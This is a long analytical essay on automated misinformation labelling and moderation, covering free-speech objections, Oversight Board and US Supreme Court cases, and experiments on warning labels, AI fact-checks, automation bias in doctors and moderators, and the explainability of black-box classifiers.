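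Another objection, made in the Danish Institute for Human Rights' *When digital platforms have to limit freedom of expression*, is that outsiders cannot inspect what a filter has decided. Even well-known organisations can fail to get an explanation. *Facebook versus the BMJ* (Coombes and Davies, 2022) reports that in October 2021 Instagram restricted the account of Cochrane, which produces respected reviews of medical evidence, for two weeks. Users who tried to tag Cochrane saw a message that it had posted false content. Cochrane suspected that its review of the drug ivermectin had prompted the restriction, but Instagram never told it why.

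People who expect their posts to be removed, demoted or given a warning may say less. The digital rights group EFF argues that scanning every upload has this chilling effect. The effect is plausible but very hard to measure, because nobody can count the posts people decided not to write.

Governments can also exploit a system built to suppress falsehood. The UN special rapporteur warned in 2019 that bans on "false" or "fake" content give authorities a "broad remit to censor the expression of unpopular, controversial or minority opinions". The Oversight Board recorded concerns that governments had asked Meta to act against protesters, critics of their pandemic policies and discussion of where the virus came from. Automation would make such a request easy to grant. Meta had trained classifiers in 19 languages to enforce its list of banned COVID-19 claims, so adding one claim to the list could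 affect posts around the world.

### Why it might not be censorship

Defenders of labelling point out that platforms have their own freedom of expression. A newspaper doesn't censor people when it declines to print their letters, and they can publish elsewhere. This argument works well for a small forum with a recognisable character, but less well for a company that invites everyone to post and supplies much of a town's news. The company may still have the right to choose what it carries, but people who depend on its choices can fairly ask it to make them carefully.

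Another reply is that freedom of speech doesn't include a right to an audience. The researcher Renée DiResta argued this in a 2018 essay for *Wired* whose title distinguished free speech from "free reach". A ranked feed has to put something first, so other posts must rank lower, and publishers can't claim a right to a neutral order because none exists. That seems correct, but it doesn't make every reason for ranking a post lower fair. A library need not put any particular book in its window, but it would be wrong to move one to the basement because of a false rumour about the author. The website's complaint is that the platform treated it worse than other publishers because of a mistake.

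Cabitza and colleagues prefer ranking to blocking partly because wrong or opaque filtering leaves readers less aware of what exists, and so less able to decide for themselves. Ranking keeps the article available, but readers who don't know that a genuineness score has pushed it down to fortieth place are hardly more aware than if the platform had blocked it.

A warning, by contrast, adds speech. Mill thought the state could require sellers to label poisons, because a buyer "cannot wish not to know" that a product is dangerous. He opposed requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase, which would have put the poison out of some people's reach. By the same reasoning, a platform may attach information to an article but should be slow to restrict access to it. But the comparison depends on the label being right, and the truth of the hospital story is in dispute in a way that the toxicity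 of arsenic is not. A label that includes its evidence ("the hospital denies this report, and no official body has confirmed it") is easier to defend than one that gives only a verdict.

The most serious reply to the charge of censorship is that falsehood damages freedom too. The Oversight Board quotes a UN special rapporteur's view that lies and propaganda "deprive individuals of autonomy, of the capacity to think critically". Medicine accepts something like this. If a surgeon lies about the risks of an operation, the patient's signature isn't informed consent, even though nobody forced her to sign. So a platform that leaves a dangerous lie alone isn't simply respecting its readers' choices. But this is a better argument for telling readers the truth than for hiding articles from them, because people who don't know what a company has hidden also lack information they need.

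Automated moderation can also spare badly paid human moderators from viewing horrific material, as EFF accepts despite criticising such automation at length. That benefit is large for violent videos and much smaller for dubious news.

### One deletion and one warning label

International human-rights law has a test for deciding when a state may restrict expression, under Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The restriction must pass on three points:

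- Legality: the rule is accessible, and clear enough for people to know what it forbids.
- Legitimate aim: it serves a purpose that the covenant recognises, such as protecting public health or the rights of others.
- Necessity and proportionality: it is the least intrusive measure that would work, and the restriction is in proportion to what it protects.

The covenant binds states, but Meta has committed to respecting human rights under a voluntary UN framework for businesses. The Oversight Board therefore applies the test to Meta as well.

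The deletion took place in France, where a user posted a video and text in October 2020 in a Facebook group with more than 500,000 members. The user accused the French medicines regulator of a scandal for refusing to authorise the antimalarial drug hydroxychloroquine, combined with the antibiotic azithromycin, as a treatment for COVID-19. The user also called hydroxychloroquine "harmless" and referred to the combination as a cure. About 50,000 people viewed the post before Facebook removed it, reasoning that people who believed in a cure might ignore health advice or medicate themselves.

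The Oversight Board's *Claimed COVID cure* ordered Facebook to restore a post it had removed. The removal had a legitimate aim but failed the tests of legality and necessity. It failed on legality because the rule did not define misinformation, and Facebook had scattered policy changes across web pages that sometimes contradicted each other. On necessity, the board had asked why no milder measure would do. Facebook replied that removal was its only measure for content that threatened imminent harm, which described the policy without justifying it. Facebook also hadn't shown that the harm was imminent. French patients couldn't get the drugs the post discussed without a prescription, and the user was trying to change government policy, not telling people to take anything.

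The board was probably right, although group members outside France might have found the drugs easier to buy. The post was misleading, since large trials had already found that hydroxychloroquine did not help hospital patients with COVID-19. A classifier that flagged the post as misleading would have been correct, but deleting it would still have been unjustified.

Facebook attached warnings to an article with no identified errors. In November 2021 *The BMJ*, a medical journal, published an investigation into Ventavia, a contractor that had helped run the main trial of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine. A former employee had supplied dozens of documents about poor research practices. Lead Stories, one of Facebook's fact-checking partners, rated the article "missing context". A person made this judgement, and Facebook's systems then applied it to people who shared the article. According to Coombes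 and Davies, some readers could not share it at all, and others received a warning that people who repeatedly shared "false information" might have their posts moved lower in the feed. Administrators of one private group saw a notice that a post linking to the article was "partly false".

Miller (2021), in *Lead Stories' Response To BMJ Open Letter*, defended the rating, arguing that the journal's headline oversold the whistleblower and that anti-vaccine activists were citing the article as proof that the whole trial was fraudulent. Coombes and Davies were writing in *The BMJ* about the journal's own dispute, so neither their account nor Miller's is neutral. *Viral Suppression* reports both sides and describes the same messages to readers.

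The Oversight Board did not rule on the "missing context" label in its opinions on COVID-19, but the same test is easy to apply. The legitimate aim is again public health, but legality is doubtful. Miller, the editor of Lead Stories, explained that the label was for true content that could mislead without more information, which describes much accurate journalism. Miller also understood that the rating did not reduce an article's distribution, but the Oversight Board later reported that Meta did demote "missing context" posts, though less strongly than false ones. Publishers had little chance of knowing what the rating did if even a fact-checker that applied it could be unsure.

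A plain note on the article would probably have passed the test of necessity. It would have usefully told readers that problems at one contractor need not invalidate a large trial, and it would have burdened almost no one. The threat to demote people who shared the article should have failed the test, because the article was accurate. The misleading claim was in the activists' posts, and Facebook could have labelled those instead.

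### What Meta removed during the pandemic, and what it took back

Meta began removing false claims about COVID-19 in January 2020. By 2022 it had a list of about 80 claims to remove, including that the disease did not exist, that 5G phone masts spread it, that vaccines made people magnetic and that hospitals killed patients to sell their organs. Meta listed a claim only if it was false and "likely to directly contribute to the risk of imminent physical harm", and relied on public health authorities to judge both. The rules exempted jokes, questions, political opinions and many personal stories. For example, a user could ask whether vaccines cause autism but could not claim that they do.

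Between March 2020 and July 2022, Meta removed 27 million posts from Facebook and Instagram and restored 1.3 million of them after appeals. That share, just under 5%, isn't an error rate, because Meta reviewed appeals only when it had the capacity, and many people whose posts it wrongly removed will not have appealed.

The best-known reversal concerned the origin of the virus. According to Rosen's page, on 8 February 2021, after consulting the World Health Organization (WHO) and others, Facebook began removing the claim that COVID-19 was "man-made or manufactured". It stopped on 26 May, citing "ongoing investigations into the origin". The ban was narrower than people often remember, because someone could claim that a natural virus had escaped from a laboratory studying it without claiming that the virus was man-made. But a moderator or classifier might easily have confused the two claims.

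The claim is still unproven, despite Facebook's change of mind. In June 2025 a WHO advisory group reported that the available evidence favoured spread from animals but did not rule out a laboratory leak. Facebook's mistake was to treat an open question as settled. It is also hard to see how a belief about the virus's origin would put anyone in imminent physical danger from the disease. Such claims may have encouraged attacks on Asian people, though, and a civil rights group told the Oversight Board that Asian Americans had become scapegoats. If that was Facebook's concern, a rule against blaming or threatening people would have addressed it more directly.

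Meta also had to change its position on a claim about the disease's mortality rate. The board attributes such changes to new information and to the evolution of the disease, either of which can make a once-reasonable rule out of date.

Doctors also regularly stop using treatments that their guidelines once recommended. But a guideline normally carries a date and cites its evidence, and researchers who disagree can publish their own results. Meta's list did not show when Meta had added or changed a claim. The board proposed bringing the rules closer to medical practice by defining "false" as false on the best evidence available at the latest review.

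Meta (2022) had asked the board whether it should keep removing these claims or switch to demotion, fact-checking or labels. The board advised it to keep removing them while the WHO's declaration of a global emergency lasted, because the alternatives seemed inadequate to the board. Fact-checkers could not keep up and had no power to check politicians, and nobody knew how much demotion reduced a post's audience. But the board also advised Meta to re-examine each of the 80 claims, hear from scientists who disagreed, and publish the requests it received from governments. The board had already recommended milder measures in the French case for claims that might cause harm but not imminently, and it repeated this advice in a Brazilian case about lockdowns.

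The board acknowledged in its opinion that this was a compromise. It depended largely on Meta's insistence that it could not apply different rules in different countries. The WHO ended the global emergency in May 2023. In a June 2023 update to *Meta Asks Oversight Board to Advise on COVID-19 Misinformation Policies* (Clegg, 2022), Meta announced a "more tailored approach", under which it would keep removing the claims only in countries that still had an emergency of their own. This suggests that Meta had found a way to vary its rules by country.

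The advice to continue was easiest to justify for claims such as "drinking bleach cures the virus", because a reader who believes that may die within days and no later discovery will show it to be true. Believing a claim about the origin of the virus did not put a reader in that kind of danger, and later evidence could show such a claim to be true.

### Governments and private companies

In the United States, the First Amendment restrains the government and leaves private companies free to moderate. Cases are harder when officials influence what the companies do. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, two states and five social media users alleged that federal officials had pressed platforms to suppress posts, including some about COVID-19. The Supreme Court ruled against them by six votes to three in June 2024, holding that they lacked standing, the legal right to bring the claim (SCOTUSblog, *Murthy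 v. Missouri*).

Howe, in *Justices side with Biden over government's influence on social media content moderation*, explains that Justice Amy Coney Barrett found no "concrete link" between the officials' conduct and the restrictions. The platforms had talked to officials but "continued to exercise their independent judgment", according to the opinion as quoted by Free Press. The court did not decide whether the pressure would have been unconstitutional. A month earlier, in a case about the National Rifle Association, it had held unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech on their behalf.

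Sperry (2024), in *What Does Murthy v Missouri Mean for Online Speech?*, complains that the ruling makes "backdoor censorship" much harder to challenge. He has a point, particularly about demotion. A user must connect a restriction on her own posts to something an official did, but she may have no record of either, because the platform holds the record of the restriction and the government holds the record of what the official did.

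*Moody v. NetChoice*, decided a few days after *Murthy*, concerned laws in Florida and Texas. AEI's *The Supreme Court’s Rebuke of Government Manipulation of the Marketplace of Ideas* quotes Justice Elena Kagan as saying the laws limited the platforms' ability "to filter, prioritize, and label" what users post. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* records that one of the lower courts had ruled that moderation is "not speech" at all. The justices disagreed and treated selecting, ordering and ranking posts as protected expression, but returned both cases to the lower courts for a fuller analysis of what the laws covered, according to Hogan Lovells' *Online speech showdown*.

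How far this protects a classifier is still uncertain. McBrien (2024), in *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class*, reads the decision as covering only curation that enforces a platform's own content guidelines. Demoting an article under a published rule against fake news would presumably qualify. *Machine Manipulation* argues that a company which delegates editing to AI gives up control and deserves less protection, and Justice Barrett raised a similar doubt in a separate opinion in *Moody*. Protection should probably depend on how much the company delegates. A company that writes the rule, chooses the threshold and checks the results is still largely making the judgement itself, so it has a stronger claim to be acting as an editor than one that buys a score and demotes whatever exceeds 0.80.

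As of late 2026, no federal law requires platforms to label or remove false news, and federal policy pushes them to moderate less. An executive order of January 2025 forbids federal officials to take part in unconstitutional censorship of Americans. The following month, the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into platforms that ban or demote users because of their views. In December 2025, the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States, including the former EU commissioner Thierry Breton, and accused them of pressing American companies to censor. The executive order addresses part of the complaint in *Murthy*. But an official who threatens a company for labelling a post also interferes with its editorial choices, and under *Moody* the Constitution protects many of those choices.

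Singapore's Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act, in force since October 2019, lets a minister act against a false statement of fact if the minister considers it in the public interest to do so. The usual order leaves the post online but requires its author to add a notice that it is false, with a link to the government's account. In January 2020, for example, the government ordered a correction to a forum post that wrongly reported a death from the new coronavirus. The next month, it had Facebook block users in Singapore from seeing the page of the *States Times Review*, a site critical of the government whose operator had refused to post corrections.

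Although it removes nothing and looks like the mildest action in the table, a correction notice is more troubling here because the state compels it and the minister who orders it may be the person the post criticises. An author has to ask the minister to reconsider before going to court. If the hospital in the example were a public one in Singapore, the health minister could order the website to declare its own story false.

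### Consent and the comparison with public health

A capable adult can refuse medical treatment, even if it would save her life, but nobody asked the website or its readers to consent to the classifier. In 1991 the philosopher Alvin Goldman used the term "epistemic paternalism" for controlling what information people receive so that they form more accurate beliefs. A platform does this if it hides an article for readers' own good. One of Goldman's examples was the courtroom, where judges keep some evidence from jurors who might give it too much weight. He thought the practice was sometimes justified. Jurors, however, know that rules of evidence exist, and lawyers for both sides can argue about what the judge leaves out.

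When Donald Oken surveyed physicians at a Chicago hospital in 1961, about 90% preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. Dennis Novack and colleagues repeated the survey elsewhere in 1979 and found that 97% preferred to tell them. The earlier doctors meant well, but their patients could not make decisions about an illness they didn't know they had. A platform that demotes an article without telling users is in a slightly better position, because it is trying to hide something false. But when it demotes a true article by mistake, it withholds true information as the doctors did, and from more people.

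Defenders of demotion can reply that medicine doesn't always require consent. In *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), the US Supreme Court let Cambridge fine a man five dollars for refusing a smallpox vaccination. The fine was not paternalistic, because its purpose was to protect other people, and even Mill accepted that preventing harm to others can justify compulsion. Misinformation can also hurt people who never read it. If a false story persuades parents to refuse a measles vaccine, their child may infect a baby who is too young to be vaccinated.

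This reply has some force, but a virus infects people whether or not they agree with it, while a false story does harm only if somebody believes it and acts on it. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued in 1972 that a state may not restrict speech merely because it leads people to believe false things, or to commit harmful acts by persuading them that the acts are worthwhile. He thought such a restriction would deny that people can judge for themselves. Scanlon later decided that this principle was too strict, partly because it would protect deceptive advertising. The difference between infection and persuasion is therefore a reason for caution, but a weaker one when readers lack the means or time to check a claim.

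In 2002 James Childress, co-author of the four principles of medical ethics, and several colleagues proposed five conditions for public health measures that override individual liberty. A measure should be effective, proportionate and necessary, it should infringe liberty as little as possible, and the authorities should justify it publicly. These conditions are close to the human-rights test. A person in quarantine knows about the restriction and can usually challenge it, and it ends when the danger of infection has passed. A secret demotion based on a score fails the condition of public justification. It may also fail on effectiveness, since Meta could not tell the Oversight Board how much demotion reduced the number of people who saw a post.

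In the hospital story, suppressing a true report or spreading a false one could harm patients, so protecting other people is a reason both to suppress the article and to spread it. Before anyone knows who is right, the platform could add a visible note that the hospital denies the report, with advice to ask a pharmacist before stopping any medicine. This would give patients some protection whether the story is true or false.

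## How readers, moderators and clinicians respond to a machine's verdict

Platforms often defend automatic labelling by saying that a label only informs readers and that a person makes the final decision. Experiments can test both claims, because both are about how people behave when they see a machine's verdict. The experiments on doctors are especially useful for testing the second claim, because researchers could deliberately give doctors wrong advice and count how often the doctors followed it.

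### Warnings and the posts without them

Warnings reduce belief in false news. Martel and Rand (2024), in *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, pooled 21 experiments in which 14,133 participants saw true and false posts, either without labels or with warnings on most of the false ones. The warnings cut belief in false headlines by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.7%. Even among those who trusted fact-checkers least, the reductions were 12.9% and 16.7%. These are relative reductions, so if 30 in 100 readers would believe a false headline without a warning, about 22 would still believe it with one.

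Labels may have a smaller effect on what people do. In an experiment with 1,450 Republicans, described on the LSE USAPP blog (2025), fact-checking labels reduced engagement with misleading posts by only 1.8 percentage points, from 57.5%. However, engagement included comments, even those saying that a post was false.

A warning on one post also affects how people read the posts around it. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, showed 5,271 Americans 12 true and 12 false headlines. For one group, six of the false headlines carried the tag "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", which Facebook had introduced after the 2016 election. On a scale from 0 to 1, the tagged headlines got an average accuracy rating of 0.187, compared with 0.220 for false headlines in the group that saw no tags. But the untagged false headlines in the first group got 0.229, and the true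 ones were also rated slightly higher than in the group without tags. About a fifth of the participants who were asked said they had taken the lack of a warning to mean that a fact-checker had approved the headline.

The effects were larger in a second experiment, with 1,568 people who were willing to share political content online. Putting a red "FALSE" stamp on three quarters of the false headlines cut the proportion that people would consider sharing from 29.8% to 16.1% for the stamped headlines, but raised it to 36.2% for the unstamped false ones.

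Whether warnings help overall therefore depends on how many false posts get one. When three quarters of the false headlines carried a warning, the average sharing rate for all false headlines fell to about 21%, so the warnings did much more good than harm. If both effects stayed the same size, putting warnings on fewer than about a third would increase the sharing of false news. The effects would probably change, because the researchers had told participants that Snopes had checked 75% of the headlines, and readers who know that checks are rare have less reason to take a missing warning as a sign that a headline is true. Still, Instagram's Community Notes covered only 3.0% of the fact-checked posts in Indicator's count, far less than a third.

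In the hospital story, if the platform wrongly labels the website's report as false and leaves the hospital's denial unlabelled, readers may doubt the report and, because of this effect, trust the denial more than if the platform had labelled nothing.

As a remedy, Pennycook and colleagues also tested putting a "TRUE" stamp on three quarters of the true headlines. The implied truth effect disappeared, and people became slightly less willing to share unstamped headlines than when no headlines were stamped.

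X's Community Notes can't currently use this remedy. Contributors may write a note saying that a post is not misleading, but X's rules prevent the note from appearing on the post. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) examined 47,899 requests in which X users asked Grok, the site's AI chatbot, to check a post. Of the posts Grok judged either true or false, it judged 51.4% true. Grok makes mistakes, so this is an estimate, but people evidently doubt many accurate posts. Contributors had written 2,981 notes confirming posts that somebody had questioned, and X displayed none of them.

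Labels that mark pictures as AI-generated cause a related confusion, because a picture's origin doesn't determine whether the claim beside it is true. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) tested such labels. According to LeeYouk's summary in *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), they reduced belief in false claims illustrated with AI-generated pictures. But participants also became more receptive to false claims with human-made pictures, and more sceptical of true claims with labelled pictures.

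### When the machine is wrong

In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) measured how mistaken fact-checks affect readers. They showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants saw no fact-checks, some saw fact-checks written by people, and others saw, or could choose to see, assessments by ChatGPT 3.5, an early version. ChatGPT correctly labelled 18 of the 20 false headlines but only 3 of the 20 true ones. It called 4 true headlines false and gave uncertain verdicts on the other 13.

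Overall, ChatGPT's assessments did not help participants tell true headlines from false ones. When it called a true headline false, the share of participants who believed the headline fell by about 13 percentage points. When it was unsure about a false headline, that share rose by 9 points, although this result is based on only two headlines.

The human fact-checks widened the gap between belief in true and false headlines by 18 points, mainly because participants believed more of the true ones. But these fact-checks were presumably right about nearly every headline, and an equally accurate machine might have done just as well. The comparison therefore doesn't show that people respond badly to a verdict because it comes from a machine.

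Results with newer models support that reading. In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, reported in *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026), fact-checks by Grok and Perplexity, a rival AI service, improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. Participants' responses depended on their party when they knew that a fact-check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. The models have also become more accurate. Wack and Warren cite a comparison on 188 posts in which Grok-3 agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9% of the time, nearly as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other (59.3%).

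DeVerna told PsyPost that the ChatGPT version in the experiment was outdated, and its poor record on true headlines should not count against current systems. The finding about wrong verdicts is harder to dismiss, because if readers now find a machine's fact-checks as convincing as a professional's, they will probably believe more of its mistakes too. *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) reports that Grok and Perplexity rated as true 21% to 28% of the posts that Community Notes had found misleading. Grok has also made many errors about breaking news, and the hospital story would be breaking news on its first day.

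A label can change what readers believe. A wrong one on the hospital story would persuade some of the townspeople that a true report was false, even though they could all still read it.

### Doctors who follow wrong advice

The second assurance depends on the reviewer noticing when the machine is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should prompt doubt, makes that less likely. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested 27 radiologists, who each read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

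A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, asked nine readers to look for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries, with and without AI marks. Some of the marks pointed to harmless features. The table combines its results with those of the mammogram experiment, as Sánchez (2026) reports them in *Augmentation or erosion?*

| Reader's experience | Mammograms rated correctly: right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly: wrong suggestion | Harmless brain scans rated unremarkable: no AI | Harmless brain scans rated unremarkable: false AI mark |
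|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience protected readers in both studies, completely in one and only partly in the other. The mammogram figures probably exaggerate the danger in a real clinic, because the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of a working product and no patient depended on the answers. The aneurysm study had only 30 readings in each cell of the table. But both studies found the same pattern, so a platform that hires inexperienced reviewers should expect results closer to the top row than the bottom one.

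A missing flag can mislead people too. Sánchez describes a study in which ten British breast-screening readers looked at cancers that an AI system had failed to mark. Their median sensitivity was 71% when they read without the system and 39% when they could see its marks elsewhere. The readers seem to have taken the absence of a mark as reassurance, much as in the implied truth effect. If a platform sends moderators only the flagged posts, no human checks for false negatives.

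Training doesn't reliably prevent these mistakes. In one trial, 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI still reasoned less accurately when a language model gave them deliberately wrong suggestions. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat. The problem isn't limited to machines either. In another experiment, wrong advice did about as much damage when doctors thought it came from a human expert.

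Doctors can do better with AI than without it. In Sweden's MASAI trial, screening with AI support had a sensitivity of 80.5%, compared with 73.8% for standard screening, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. In a trial with written cases, however, doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored 76% and those who couldn't scored 74%, although GPT-4 scored 92% by itself.

Sánchez suggests an explanation that neither trial tested. A radiologist can check a mark on a mammogram by looking at that part of the image, whereas checking a proposed diagnosis takes almost as much reasoning as making one. If this is right, news reviewers are in the harder position, because a score of 0.83 doesn't point to anything in the hospital story that they could look at and see to be false. GPT-4 is now several generations old, but a more accurate model would not remove the difficulty, because its mistakes would be rarer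 and reviewers would have less practice at spotting them.

### Whether skills fade

A reviewer who relies on a machine for long enough might lose the ability to correct it. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, the rate fell to 22.4% in the colonoscopies they did without AI. The study only compared two periods, so differences in the patients or the season may explain part of the fall.

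Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found no such loss in Norway. They followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Inexperienced doctors found one in 31.9% of colonoscopies before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after they stopped using it. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the rate after AI was no longer distinguishable from the rate before it. Experienced doctors stayed between 26% and 29% throughout, so AI had no measurable effect on them.

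The Polish doctors were still using AI for some of their patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues think the loss may therefore be temporary. That would reassure a hospital that sometimes has to manage without its AI system for a long period, but it would be less reassuring for one that uses AI every day, because its doctors need to be alert while using it.

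Fact-checkers could lose practice in the same way, but a more immediate risk is that people stop doing the work. Glauser reports that submissions to Community Notes fell substantially around the time X launched the Grok bot in March 2025. The timing doesn't prove that Grok was the cause. If it was, X got faster fact-checking but lost some of the volunteers who might have caught Grok's errors. Readers may not catch those errors themselves, since *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found no lasting improvement in people's own ability to tell true from false after conversations with an AI system.

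### What moderators have time to do

In *The Trauma Floor* (2019), the journalist Casey Newton described a contractor's office in Phoenix where a moderator might judge up to 400 Facebook posts a day and spend less than 30 seconds on each. Paul Barrett's *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?* (2020), a report for New York University, put Facebook's workload at about three million posts a day for about 15,000 reviewers. Even if every reviewer worked every day, that is 200 posts each, or less than two and a half minutes per post in an eight-hour shift. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in 2018 that reviewers made the wrong call in more than one case in ten, depending on the type of content.

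These figures are several years old and cover everything from nudity to threats. Thirty seconds may be enough to judge a nude photograph, but a moderator reviewing the hospital story would only have time to read the headline and the score, and would not learn what was in the drug. Meta's outside fact-checkers can investigate properly, but they reach only a small part of the queue.

Reversal rates are hard to interpret. The share of COVID-19 posts that Meta restored after appeals doesn't measure how often reviewers overruled a classifier. Even a rate that did would need to be compared with the share of flags that were wrong. The hypothetical classifier described earlier was wrong in 4,950 of its 5,900 flags, so careful reviewers would reverse 84% of them. If reviewers reversed only 5%, the company could present this as proof of the classifier's accuracy, even though they were approving almost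 every flag.

### When human review is a real check

Reviewers need enough time, evidence that doesn't come from the machine, the authority to overrule it, and feedback on their mistakes.

Reviewing the 5,900 flags would take about 49 hours at 30 seconds each, or about three years for one person at an hour each. But reviewers who recognise 90% of the wrong flags would leave 495 genuine articles mislabelled, while those who recognise 20% would leave 3,960. To save time, a platform could assign a second fact-checker only to stories where a wrong label would do the most harm, much as the MASAI trial used a second reader only for high-risk cases.

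Reviewers do better with source material than with a machine's explanation of it. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants checked AI-generated answers using a full document, selected passages from it, or a language model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer. The passages made people faster without reducing their accuracy. The explanations also made them faster, but people relied on them too much and made more mistakes. So a moderator reviewing the hospital story should see the drug's recall record and the hospital's statement before any summary by the classifier.

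It also helps if the reviewer reaches a verdict before seeing the machine's. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reused data from the ChatGPT experiment among others, found that combining independent judgements by people and AI was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice. A platform could hide the score until the reviewer has recorded an opinion, and send disagreements to someone else. Radiologists could work this way too, and they have an advantage over moderators because a mammogram provides evidence about the cancer, whereas a moderator can't check a claim about the drug from the post alone.

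Doctors normally have the authority to reject a machine's suggestion, though worries about liability may influence them. The moderators Newton described had much less freedom. Facebook wanted 95% accuracy, auditors rechecked a sample of each moderator's decisions, and a moderator could be fired for a few mistakes in a week. Moderators in such a system are safest making the decision they expect the auditor to make. If moderator and auditor can both see the classifier's score, both have a reason to go along with it.

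Medicine is furthest ahead of moderation in the feedback people get on whether a decision was right. An endoscopist gets a laboratory report on the tissue, and a screening programme eventually learns about many of the cancers it missed. A moderator usually learns only whether an auditor agreed, and an auditor who spent 30 seconds on the hospital story knows no more about the drug than the moderator did.

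Platforms could borrow a method from airport security, where software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage to check whether screeners notice them. A platform could add stories already known to be true or false to the review queue, give them wrong classifier scores, and later tell reviewers which ones they misjudged. This would show how often reviewers overrule the classifier when it is wrong, and the platform could publish that figure alongside its claim that a person makes the final decision.

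## Explaining a decision and allowing a challenge

Suppose the platform has demoted the story about the contaminated drug, and the story is true. The website's editor wants to know why the platform demoted it and how to get the decision reversed. A patient who doubts a diagnosis wants much the same things. The decisions of modern classifiers are hard to explain because these systems combine millions or billions of learned numbers in ways that even their developers can't follow. Researchers call such a system opaque, or a black box.

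### Whether proof of accuracy is enough

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors shouldn't insist on an explanation if a system demonstrably works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and nobody is sure why lithium stabilises mood. Explanations can also mislead. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, because a plausible theory implied that this would stop the disease returning, but trials later showed that the theory was false. London called a blanket preference for simple models "a lethal prejudice", because patients' health suffers if doctors use a simpler program when an opaque one would detect more disease.

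London also wanted hospitals to use each system only for the specific task it had been tested on. In one well-known case, a program that predicted deaths from pneumonia gave patients with asthma a lower risk than other patients. They did die less often, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. The program's predictions were correct under that practice, and would have become dangerous only if a hospital had used them to decide who needed intensive care. Likewise, proof that Facebook's classifier predicts fact-checkers' verdicts well does not establish that it can identify which stories are true.

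Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a similar position, which they call computational reliabilism. On this view, a doctor is justified in believing a program's result if the program reliably produces correct results, even if nobody can follow the calculation. Evidence of reliability can come from tests against known answers, checks that the results don't depend on quirks of the model, the program's track record and expert judgement. Durán and Jongsma doubt that explanations can replace this evidence. Developers often explain an opaque program with a second program, which might produce a heat map of the parts of an image that most affected the result, but somebody then has to show that the second program describes the first correctly.

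But a justified belief does not determine what to do. Durán and Jongsma imagine a program that predicts a dangerous infection in a premature baby. Two doctors believe the prediction and put safety first, but one gives antibiotics immediately, while the other waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects.

Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) reply in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* that in medicine, questions of what to believe and what to do are not always easy to separate. In the baby's case, for example, whoever set the threshold for a "high" risk has already made part of the doctor's decision.

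Other critics think doctors need to know a program's reasons in order to use it well. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) points out that accuracy helps patients only if doctors respond to it sensibly. Doctors may ignore a program they don't understand, so a less accurate one that they can follow might do more good. *Critical Engagement* (Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu, 2025) describes a doctor whose program recommends a different treatment from hers, partly because of the patient's ethnicity. She investigates and finds a genetic risk she had overlooked. With an opaque program, she could only have deferred to the recommendation or rejected it. Lim and colleagues present being able to investigate as a benefit to weigh against accuracy, and don't claim that every medical program must be transparent.

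In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), Durán and Jongsma accept that doctors should at least be able to judge whether an output is reasonable and whether the input data are sound. Both sides want strong evidence of accuracy and a doctor who can question the result. They differ mainly on how much of the program's reasoning the doctor has to see.

### Reliability that a publisher cannot check

The reliability defence is hard to sustain for news, even if everyone accepts the test results. If 1% of articles are fake, the hypothetical classifier described earlier is right about only 16% of the articles it flags. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* (Schmidt and Blatt, 2026) says that a reliable way of forming beliefs must, at a minimum, produce more true beliefs than false ones. Believing that an article is fake because the classifier flagged it falls far short of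 that requirement. A similarly small share of people recalled after breast screening have cancer, but a recall leads only to another test, whereas labelling an article "false" asserts something that the flag doesn't justify.

Schmidt and Blatt also ask how an outsider could know that a system is reliable. Most people affected by a program can't examine the tests, so they have to rely on certifiers, independent bodies that assess systems against recognised standards. A certifier needs to see the main design choices and the problems the developers expect, but not every step of the calculation. Schmidt and Blatt add that systems should have to be more reliable when the stakes are higher, and that deliberate attacks on a system can make earlier evidence about it outdated.

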